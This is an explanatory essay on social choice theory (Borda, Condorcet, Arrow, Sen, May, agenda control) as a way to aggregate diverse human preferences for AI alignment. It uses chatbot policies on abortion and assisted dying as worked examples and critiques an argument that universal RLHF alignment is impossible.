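# Social choice and preference aggregation as ways of deriving collective values for AI systems

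## What does it mean to give an AI system a group's values?

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many individuals' preferences into one collective decision or ranking. Economists, philosophers and mathematicians developed it mostly for elections, committees and public policy. More recently, AI researchers have taken it up because people disagree about how AI systems should behave. A developer who wants a system to reflect the values of a group (its users, a country, humanity) needs a way to combine its members' differing views into one.

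Chatbots' answers about abortion show how the problem arises. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems on five topics. In most of the abortion conversations, a simulated user first revealed a political leaning in small talk. In all of them, the user asked "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT declined to take a position in only 7% of its answers, while Google's Gemma declined in all 900 of its answers. Anthropic's Claude declined with nearly all users, but took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative ones. All six systems readily adapted to the user's taste on pineapple pizza, so Timoneda interprets the refusals on abortion as a policy rather than a lack of ability.

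A user who wants a frank opinion would be dissatisfied with Gemma, and one who thinks a machine shouldn't offer opinions on abortion would be dissatisfied with GPT. The obvious compromise is to give each side a paragraph. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested such answers with 7,434 Americans across 20 contested issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of the balanced answers was 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. Answers that argued one side scored about 0.75 with that side and below 0.5 with the other.

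Balanced answers did well overall, but on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued their side. Stray and colleagues attribute the drop to dislike of seeing the opposing case at all. Their standard of neutrality also involves a choice. It favors the best answer that both sides approve of equally, which gives two camps the same weight even if one is far larger. They note that someone might prefer approval in proportion to each camp's size.

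Tailoring the answer to each user doesn't solve the problem either. GPT did this to some extent in Timoneda's test, where its average position ranged from 8.40 to 4.82 depending on the user's politics, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). But people disagree about whether a chatbot should do this, and somebody still has to set the default for users who have revealed nothing about themselves.

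People disagree about how an AI should answer as well as about yes-or-no verdicts. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what good answers to contested prompts should do and avoid. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants gave positive ratings to two incompatible criteria: sticking to the economics, without moral or religious commentary, and pointing out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

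### The vocabulary of social choice

The mathematical study of voting goes back mainly to two Frenchmen of the late eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. To illustrate their ideas, suppose three people rank three possible replies to the abortion question: taking a side, setting out both sides, or declining to answer.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
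| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | Both sides | Takes a side | Declines |
| Person 2 | Declines | Both sides | Takes a side |
| Person 3 | Takes a side | Both sides | Declines |

The full list of everyone's rankings is a *preference profile*. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns individual preferences into a collective choice, ranking or score. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, then adds up the points. Here the two-sided reply gets 4 points, the reply that takes a side gets 3, and the refusal gets 2.

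Condorcet compared options by head-to-head majority votes instead. An option that beats every other option is a *Condorcet winner*, and in this profile it is the two-sided reply again, by two votes to one each time. The two methods do not always produce the same winner. Condorcet also found that majorities can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no option beats all the rest.

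In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow shifted attention from particular rules to what any rule could achieve. Since then, theorists have worked largely with *axioms*, which are properties they ask an aggregation rule to satisfy. Anonymity requires that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the outcome, so all votes weigh the same. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking places it higher. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of mild-looking axioms only if it makes one individual a dictator. Axioms are attractive for AI because people can argue about a rule's properties before they know which answers will win under it.

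### Where people's views enter an AI system

Developers bring people's views into a language model mainly through comparisons of answers and through written principles.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), human raters see a prompt with two or more answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each answer a single score, so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Researchers call the result a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. Developers used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Timoneda.

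The usual way of training an AI system on raters' preferences aggregates those preferences, even though nobody votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That has worked on tasks where raters largely agree. When raters hold different values, a developer who fits one score per answer has implicitly chosen an aggregation rule, which under idealised conditions ranks answers as the Borda count does. If the developer then optimises hard for those scores in the last step of training, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large share of the model's responses towards the higher-scoring answer.

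Constitution-style training starts from a written list of principles. Anthropic presented its method, Constitutional AI, as a way to address some practical problems with having people compare answers: raters may have to read disturbing material, and they struggle to keep up as answers grow more numerous and complex. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model repeatedly revises its own answers to fit principles from the list. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and developers use those judgments to train the reward model.

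The disagreement then moves to which principles to include, how to word them, and which one gives way when two conflict. Developers usually write these documents themselves. Anthropic calls Claude's current constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude", and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public supplied the principles through an online deliberation platform.

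A written principle also doesn't fully determine what a model does. Under character traits that Anthropic has written for Claude, it should give information or different perspectives on topics such as abortion instead of opinions. Claude still gave Timoneda's strongly conservative users a position about a third of the time. Human raters may also have such documents when they compare answers, and they apply them with their own judgment, so in practice written principles and human comparisons mix.

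### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers must make three decisions in any attempt to derive an AI system's values from a group.

*Standing* means being among those whose values count at all. Baum uses the example of a self-driving car. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, they have standing, but everyone else who lives with its pollution does not. Driving style affects that pollution, since one study Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. Elections leave out children, although about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, but no one can survey them. In RLHF, the people whom the developer recruits as raters have standing by default.

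*Measurement* concerns how designers find out what those people value. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and either could be said to reflect her real view. The problem extends beyond people who act against their stated values. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ran from −6%, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Baum attributes much of that spread to differences in method. A similar problem could well arise with chatbots, because a person who endorses a principle in the abstract may still prefer an answer that breaks it.

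*Aggregation* is the step that social choice theory has studied most. Baum uses Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a cautionary case. Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so those who engaged with it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have turned out better. Less conspicuous aggregation rules matter too. Hitzig and colleagues had about 15 criteria per prompt, some of them in conflict, and reduced these to a core list of at most four by keeping highly rated criteria that were compatible with one another. This is a sensible way to get a usable list, but they acknowledge that the list often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

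Baum adds that designers cannot leave these decisions to the process. A vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The same objection applies to proposals that seem to spare designers these decisions, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that a superintelligent system should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and then act on that. Someone must still specify whose wishes the system extrapolates and how it combines them.

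### Why use the group's values at all?

If designers have to make ethical decisions anyway, they could build in the values they think right. Baum identifies three reasons people give for consulting the group instead.

One reason to give an AI system a group's values is procedural fairness, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Yudkowsky gave this reason for his own proposal, arguing that the people who program an AI have no prior claim to a bigger vote than the rest of humanity. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the same idea, that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people about how its models should answer, then decided through internal review which of the resulting changes to adopt. It also accepted that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. Baum objects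 that consultation only reduces how far designers impose their own views. That seems right, but the reduction still has some value for people who would otherwise have had no say.

Some designers would also rather not make ethical decisions themselves and hope to leave them to society. OpenAI hints at this reluctance in its account of the Model Spec, where it says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Baum thinks the wish to avoid ethics is no reason to use social choice, because deciding who has standing, how to measure their values and how to combine them already involves ethics.

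The remaining reason is the wisdom of crowds, the hope that many people's values will be better than one person's. Baum asks what "better" means here. Judging the crowd's values by the crowd's own view would be circular, so the standard has to come from an ethical view that the designers fixed beforehand, which the fairness argument was meant to avoid. The wisdom-of-crowds argument is stronger for questions of fact, such as whether the climate is warming, because the truth provides an independent standard. There is no comparable standard for deciding whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion on abortion. Conitzer and colleagues use the argument mainly for factual questions, where people give feedback about whether answers are true.

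Baum concludes that the three decisions deserve more attention than whether to use social choice. Conitzer and colleagues start from much the same difficulties but support using it. Their position paper, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, is the usual starting point for the current literature. They argue that developers should use social choice methods to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer and feedback more accurate. They also expect broader buy-in, a practical benefit that Baum does not list.

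In a basic version of RLHF, one rater ranks the answers to a given prompt and the ranking goes straight into training. In one proposal, Conitzer and colleagues would have a jury rank the same answers, combine the rankings by a rule the developer has chosen openly, and train the reward model on the collective ranking. They offer this as a sketch and leave large questions open, including whether anonymity is the right axiom when some raters have more experience than others.

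The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues reviews the current state of the field, which now has theorems about the aggregation rules inside common training methods and about where those rules fail. It also explains why results about elections do not carry over directly. Every voter in an election can rank the handful of candidates, but raters compare only a tiny sample of a chatbot's effectively unlimited possible answers. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate to prompts, answers and people that it has no data on. Users also interact only with the policy, which may violate the axioms its designers wanted even if the reward model satisfies all of them.

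## Can the same votes yield different winners?

In the three-person abortion example, the Borda count and head-to-head majority votes chose the same reply. With a different mix of opinions, common voting rules can choose different winners from the same ballots. Suppose 100 people rank three policies for how a chatbot should handle questions about assisted dying. The chatbot could refuse to discuss the subject (R), give a neutral summary (N), or recommend a course of action (A).

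| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Refuse (R) | Neutral summary (N) | Recommend (A) |
| 35 | Recommend (A) | Neutral summary (N) | Refuse (R) |
| 25 | Neutral summary (N) | Recommend (A) | Refuse (R) |

Under *plurality* rule, the option with the most first choices wins. Here that is R, with 40. But the other 60 people all rank R last, so R would lose a head-to-head vote against either N or A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Borda noticed in the eighteenth century that plurality can elect an option that loses every such vote.

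*Instant runoff*, which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating until one option has a majority. Here N is eliminated first. Its 25 supporters all prefer A to R, so A wins by 60 to 40.

N is nevertheless the Condorcet winner, since it beats R by 60 to 40 and A by 65 to 35. *Copeland's rule* scores each option by its head-to-head wins and losses, so it chooses N. The Borda count also chooses N, with 125 points for N, 95 for A and 80 for R.

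Under *approval voting*, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The same rankings can produce different winners, depending on how many options each person approves. If everyone approves only their first choice, R wins with 40 marks. If everyone approves their top two, N wins with 100. If N's supporters also approve A while everyone else approves a single option, A wins with 60. All of these ballots are honest, and scholars disagree about whether this flexibility is a strength.

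The case for R looks weak, since it won only because its two rivals split the opposition. Choosing between N and A is harder, because nobody ranks N last but only a quarter of the people rank it first.

Real elections can also have different winners under different voting rules. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The Republican, Kurt Wright, would have won under plurality. The Progressive, Bob Kiss, won under instant runoff, which the city used. The Democrat, Andy Montroll, would have beaten any other candidate head-to-head.

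Under instant runoff, extra support can also make a winner lose. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) shows this with the ballots from Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, which Mary Peltola won although Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. If 6,000 people who voted only for Sarah Palin had instead ranked Peltola first, Palin would have been eliminated before Begich. Most of her remaining voters' second choices would have gone to him, and Peltola would have lost the final round.

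### Borda against Condorcet

Borda and Condorcet disagreed about what a good rule should do, and their followers still disagree. In an example that Condorcet published in 1785, 81 people rank three options. X beats Y by 41 votes to 40 and easily beats the third option, so X is the Condorcet winner. But Y wins the Borda count by 109 points to 101. X and Y each come last on 11 ballots, but Y has 39 first places to X's 31, so any rule that awards points by position, with more for first place than for second, will put Y ahead of X.

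Supporters of the Condorcet winner argue that it is stable, because no majority would vote to replace it with any single rival. The mathematician Donald Saari defends Y by pointing out that some of the 81 ballots form balanced sets, in which each option comes first, second and third equally often. It seems natural to let these ballots cancel out. Of the 48 people who remain, 28 prefer Y to X and 20 prefer X to Y.

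Both arguments are reasonable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unsettled. Stability probably matters more for a policy that opponents can challenge at any time, such as a chatbot's default behaviour.

### Majorities that go in circles

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. Suppose only three people vote on the assisted-dying policies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
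| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | R | N | A |
| Person 2 | N | A | R |
| Person 3 | A | R | N |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer R to N, persons 1 and 2 prefer N to A, and persons 2 and 3 prefer A to R. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*.

Each person's preferences make sense. Person 3, for example, might dislike fence-sitting and so want either a recommendation or silence. The group's preferences go in a circle because a different pair of people makes up each majority. Anyone who prefers R to N and N to A must also prefer R to A to be consistent, but only Person 1 holds both of those views, so the other two can consistently prefer A to R.

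A rule that treats all voters and all policies alike cannot pick a single winner from these ballots. If we rename R as N, N as A, and A as R, we get the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Any argument for choosing R would be an equally good argument for choosing N. The rule has to declare a tie or choose by something other than the ballots, such as a lottery.

Cycles cannot arise if people broadly agree on how the options line up. In the 100-person example, the policies run from the least directive (R) through N to the most directive (A), and everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. These preferences are *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such preferences never produce majority cycles and that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. If we line up the 100 people by their favourite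 policy, the middle falls among N's supporters. Person 3 breaks the pattern by ranking the middle policy last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports some experimental evidence that group discussion makes preferences more single-peaked.

Cycles are rare in political elections. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 99.63% of 538 American elections, 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined. One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

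By contrast, Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls on a free voting website. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Ties probably account for some of the polls without one, since they are much more likely with so few voters.

It's unclear which of these cases is closer to choosing among a chatbot's answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if raters rank answers at random, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But raters don't rank at random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely. A cycle among bad answers also does little harm if some other answer beats them all.

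### May's theorem

With only two options, there is a strong argument for majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules that give a result, possibly a tie, for every possible combination of votes. *May's theorem* states that, for two options, such a rule satisfies the following three axioms if and only if it is majority rule:

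- Anonymity: swapping two voters' ballots never changes the outcome.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the outcome switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and someone changes their vote in its favour, that option wins outright.

To prove this, suppose equal numbers vote for R and N, some people abstain, and the rule chooses R. If everyone who voted switches sides, neutrality requires N to win. But the ballots are the same as before, only cast by different people, so anonymity requires R to win again. The only result that fits both axioms is a tie. If one of the abstainers then votes for N, positive responsiveness makes N the winner, and N still wins if more abstainers vote for it. The option with more votes must therefore always win.

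The theorem also helps identify which conditions other rules violate. If a chatbot refuses to discuss assisted dying unless two thirds of people want it to, the rule violates neutrality by favouring refusal. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the presumption of innocence also favours one verdict for good reasons. If neither option can win without two thirds of the vote, one extra vote may fail to break a tie, which violates positive responsiveness. Counting doctors' ballots twice violates anonymity, though some people would defend doing so.

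With three or more options, the axioms no longer single out one rule. Ranking two options gives the same information as voting for one of them, but ranking three gives more, and there are many even-handed ways to use it. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) points out that the Borda count satisfies natural extensions of all three axioms. So does any other rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, at least when nobody is indifferent between options.

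These points-based rules share a defect: deleting a losing option can change the winner. Suppose seven people rank the assisted-dying policies. Three rank them N, A, R, two rank them A, R, N, one ranks them A, N, R, and one ranks them R, N, A. The Borda count gives A 9 points, N 8 and R 4, so A wins. If the developer drops R from the list, N beats A by four votes to three, although nobody has changed their mind about N and A.

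Horan and colleagues therefore add the requirement that removing options which weren't chosen leaves the choice unchanged. Where a Condorcet winner exists and nobody is indifferent between options, only the rule that chooses the Condorcet winner satisfies all the axioms. This is a good argument for Condorcet's side of the dispute with Borda. But they also prove that no rule satisfies the axioms when the range of profiles is much wider than those with a Condorcet winner. Arrow's better-known theorem proves a related impossibility from different axioms.

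### Who sets the agenda?

When majorities cycle, whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with three voters and four options, which could be four drafts of a chatbot policy:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Person 2 | W | X | Y | Z |
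| Person 3 | Z | W | X | Y |

Suppose all three voters prefer X to Y, but the chair wants Y. The chair holds a series of votes and eliminates the loser of each. W beats X, Z beats W, and then Y beats Z, each by two votes to one. Y becomes the policy, and the chair can truthfully say that a majority approved every step.

The McKelvey–Schofield theorem generalises this. Suppose that assisted-dying policies differ in how much practical detail the chatbot gives and how firmly it urges the user to see a doctor, so that each policy is a point on a plane. Three people's ideal policies form a triangle, and each person prefers policies closer to their own ideal. No point lies on all three sides of a triangle, so any policy is off at least one side. The two people whose ideals are at the ends of that side would both prefer a policy slightly closer to it, and they are a majority. Every policy therefore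 loses to some other policy.

Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies vary along several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point. Norman Schofield published a related result in 1978, and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the 1976 result to a much broader class of preferences. Exceptions to these results require an unusually symmetrical spread of opinion. On a single dimension, the problem disappears if preferences are single-peaked, because of Black's result about the middle voter.

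Agenda setters have limited power. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions for complete control. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to choose the number and order of the votes, and people must vote sincerely and notice tiny differences between proposals. If the final vote must be between a proposal and the existing policy, as parliamentary procedure normally requires, the setter can only get something that a majority prefers to that policy.

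Even a setter with all these advantages can reach some outcomes much more easily than others. Feld and colleagues show that majority votes tend to pull policy towards the centre of opinion. Moving it outwards typically takes many votes, or proposals that swing far from one side to the other, especially when opinion is close to having a single balanced centre.

A developer who puts revised policies to a panel one at a time would have several of the agenda setter's advantages. Members who can't see what comes next have little choice but to vote sincerely, and the developer may have thousands of their past ratings as a guide to their preferences. The developer probably couldn't get an extreme policy through in a few rounds, but could plausibly choose among moderate ones. Publishing the full list of options and ending with a vote between the winning option and the current policy would reduce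 this power.

### How often does the rule matter?

Different voting rules usually produce the same winner in political elections. Fox and Bruyns cite a 2024 analysis of American ranked-ballot elections in which every pair of rules compared produced the same winner in most cases. The rate was lowest for plurality and a version of the Borda count, at about 76%.

Disagreements between voting rules follow some pattern. In simulated American elections, *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) finds that plurality tends to elect more ideologically extreme candidates than the ranked methods do. The Borda count often elects someone closer to the median voter than either instant runoff or Condorcet methods. Someone who cares about moderation could choose a rule on that basis, but would then be favouring one kind of outcome in advance.

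A more neutral test is to split the voters into two groups and check whether a rule gives similar results for both. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) applies this test to 25 American municipal elections. In 21 of them, at least one rule ranked the candidates identically in both groups, but it wasn't always the same rule. The two groups' rankings also tended to differ more when there were many candidates. This is a reason to expect the choice of rule to matter more for chatbots, which have far more possible answers than an election has candidates.

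People's rankings therefore don't always settle what the group wants. Two developers could count the same 100 ballots on assisted dying by different methods, and one could honestly report that the public wants the AI to refuse while the other reports that it wants a recommendation. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, calls the choice of method itself a value judgment.

Some sets of ballots produce the same winner under several voting rules. If 55 of the 100 people had ranked the neutral summary first and the other 45 had ranked it second, it would win under plurality, instant runoff, Copeland's rule and the Borda count. But an option with a majority of first choices can still lose under some rules. If 51 people rank the policies R, N, A and the other 49 rank them N, A, R, then R wins under the first three of those rules, while N wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. Some would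 call this a failure to respect the majority, and others a sensible compromise that spares 49 people their last choice. Developers can at least commit to a rule before they see the ballots, so that they don't choose it for its winner.

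## What do Arrow's and Sen's theorems rule out?

Every rule in the assisted-dying example had a defect, such as vote-splitting or cycles. Arrow's theorem shows that no cleverer way of combining rankings would avoid all such defects. With at least three options and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile, however unusual people's opinions are.
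- *Complete and transitive ranking*: the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

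The ban on dictators is very weak, since a rule that let two people out of a million decide everything would satisfy it. Anonymity, which requires weighing all votes equally, is much stronger. Any anonymous rule has no dictator, so it must break one of the other four conditions.

In practice, the condition that voting rules violate is usually independence. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality. If Rubio's supporters moved him to last place, Kasich would win with 60%. Independence forbids this change because no voter's ranking of Kasich against Trump has changed. Maskin notes that nearly every rule in use satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and the ban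 on dictators, but very few satisfy independence. Head-to-head majority voting does, but it can produce cycles.

### How the proof works

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) proves that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator, by showing how to identify that person. The argument works for any options, including the three assisted-dying policies: refuse (R), neutral summary (N) and recommend (A).

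Suppose every voter ranks N either first or last. The collective ranking must then also put N at the top or the bottom, even if the voters split evenly. Suppose instead that it put R at least as high as N, and N at least as high as A. Now let every voter who ranks R above A swap the two. Since N is first or last on every ballot, the swap doesn't change how any voter compares N with R or A. By independence, R is still at least as high as N, and N at least as high as A, so R is at least as high as A. But every voter now prefers A to R, so unanimity puts A above R, a contradiction.

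Next, suppose every voter ranks N last, so that unanimity puts N at the bottom of the collective ranking. One at a time, the voters move N from last place to first. Once they have all done so, N must be at the top, so at some point one voter's move lifts it off the bottom. Call this voter Vera. N is still first or last on every ballot, so it jumps straight to the top.

Vera decides between A and R. Suppose she ranks A first, N second and R third. The voters who moved before her keep N first, the voters after her keep N last, and all of them rank A and R however they like. Everyone compares A with N as they did just before Vera's move, when N was at the bottom of the group's ranking, so A beats N. Everyone compares N with R as they did just after her move, when N was at the top of the group's ranking, so N beats R. Therefore A beats R. By independence, the position of N on the ballots can't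 affect the group's order of A and R, so A beats R whenever Vera prefers it, even if everyone else disagrees. The same argument works with A and R exchanged.

That leaves the comparisons that involve N. If the voters move R up their ballots instead of N, the same reasoning shows that someone decides between N and A. This must be Vera, because she changed the collective order of N and A when she moved N, which she couldn't have done if somebody else always decided it. Moving A instead shows that she also decides between N and R, so Vera is a dictator.

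Arrow's proof constructs new ballots at every step, so it needs unrestricted domain. It shows only that a bad case must exist. Arrow later said that most systems don't work badly all the time, and that what he had proved is that every system can work badly at times.

Scholars disagree about how much this matters for democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), some agree with the political scientist William Riker that the theorem shows government by the will of the people to be an incoherent illusion. Others reply that a reasonable rule need not satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. The second view seems more plausible, because the independence condition in particular is open to serious objections.

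### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) finds a conflict that doesn't depend on Arrow's independence condition. He starts from the idea that some choices belong to one person. For example, if you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer white.

Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) retells Sen's best-known example. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would rather make Prude read it.

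| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only what Prude reads, so his preference that nobody read it should decide. Likewise, Lewd's preference for reading the book himself should decide between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by unanimity society should too. Society therefore prefers Prude reading to Lewd reading, Lewd reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to Prude reading. Any outcome society picks overrides either a private choice or a unanimous preference.

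Sen's theorem generalises the example. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each decide how society ranks at least one pair of options. No rule can meet this requirement, respect unanimity and find a best option for every possible preference profile. Sen's theorem assumes less than Arrow's about the rule's output, which need not be a full transitive ranking.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), explains why the unanimous choice looks illiberal. Prude ends up reading a book he dislikes because Lewd wants to corrupt him and he wants to protect Lewd. One response is to restrict unanimity, for example by applying it to the choice of a system of rights rather than to each outcome under it. Another is to assume that people don't have such meddlesome preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of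 escape is harder to use under Philip Pettit's republican conception of freedom, which faces a version of the same paradox.

For an AI assistant that serves one user at a time, a private sphere could cover whatever affects only that user, such as whether the assistant swears, how blunt it is, or whether it will discuss assisted dying frankly with an adult who asks. A developer could let each user set these. If the book in Sen's example were a frank conversation, Lewd would have one and Prude would not, although both would prefer the reverse. The developer would be ignoring a unanimous preference, but this seems a small drawback, since Lewd and Prude share that preference only because each cares about what happens in the other's chat.

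The private sphere doesn't include answers that help a user harm someone else. RLHF also tends to erode it, because raters usually compare answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. They are often like neighbours voting on the colour of someone's walls. If a developer trains a single default on their votes, individual users have no protected choices unless the developer adds them separately.

### Does Arrow's theorem make universal alignment impossible?

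Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies both theorems to RLHF and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The argument assumes that each rater has a complete and transitive ranking of a model's outputs, and that training must combine these rankings into one collective preference. A democratic rule for combining them should treat raters equally and satisfy Arrow's conditions, but no rule can. Mishra infers that no unique voting rule exists for aligning a model democratically.

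The argument from Sen also relies on users having private preferences that others should have no say in. For example, a student might not want to encounter language they consider racist. Sen's theorem shows that no rule satisfying unrestricted domain and unanimity can guarantee that such preferences are respected for more than one person. Mishra concludes that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and that developers should therefore disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups or tasks.

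Some of the premises fit AI training well. A reward model gives every answer one score, so it produces a complete and transitive ranking. Unrestricted domain is also reasonable, because a developer must choose a training method before knowing what raters will disagree about. But users interact with the policy, which only has to give each answer a probability, so the final system doesn't need a collective ranking. Dropping the ranking doesn't remove every difficulty, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes a similar impossibility for rules that only pick a winner and are meant to reward honest voting.

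Independence is the weakest premise. Standard RLHF produces a Borda-like ranking, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also describes. This ranking violates independence, so Arrow's theorem does not rule it out. The violation is a defect only if independence is worth having, and Mishra adopts independence from Arrow without defending it separately.

It also doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem that several rules are equally good, only that no rule meets all of its conditions. Developers have a choice of rules because they can give up different conditions. The recommendation to disclose the rule is still sensible, since the choice can change the winner.

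Mishra's illustration of that point contains two errors. In the example, 30% of raters rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality selects output 2, with 45% of first choices, not output 1 as Mishra reports. Majority rule selects no output, not output 2 as Mishra reports, because 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1.

The example for Sen's theorem doesn't work as printed either. A model can describe a political party as fascist, as not fascist, or as too complicated for either label. Rater A ranks these "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets B decide between "not fascist" and "complicated", and puts "complicated" above "fascist", as both raters do. This gives a consistent order with "not fascist" at the top. A cycle appears only if A also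 decides between "fascist" and "not fascist". But what a chatbot tells everyone about a party doesn't seem private to either rater.

Sen's theorem holds despite these mistakes, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion about every user. It rules out a guarantee that covers all possible preferences. If nobody cares what happens in other people's chats, a developer can respect every user's private choices without violating unanimity. If some people do care, the developer can still let users decide and accept that this will occasionally violate unanimity. A user whose views match the collective choice on everything is not misaligned with the model.

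*Mission Impossible*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for a narrower claim that does hold: if groups make conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same context, no single policy can satisfy them all, apart from degenerate cases. This argument doesn't depend on Arrow's or Sen's theorem. It rules out universal alignment in the sense of one fixed set of answers that satisfies everyone, but a system could still answer differently depending on who is asking, at least where the answer mainly affects that person.

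Mishra's proposal to align models with narrower groups helps only as far as the members of each group agree. Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people choosing among three or more options, so aligning a model with one school raises the same problem as aligning it with the whole world, though disagreements within the school might be milder.

### Ways out and what they cost

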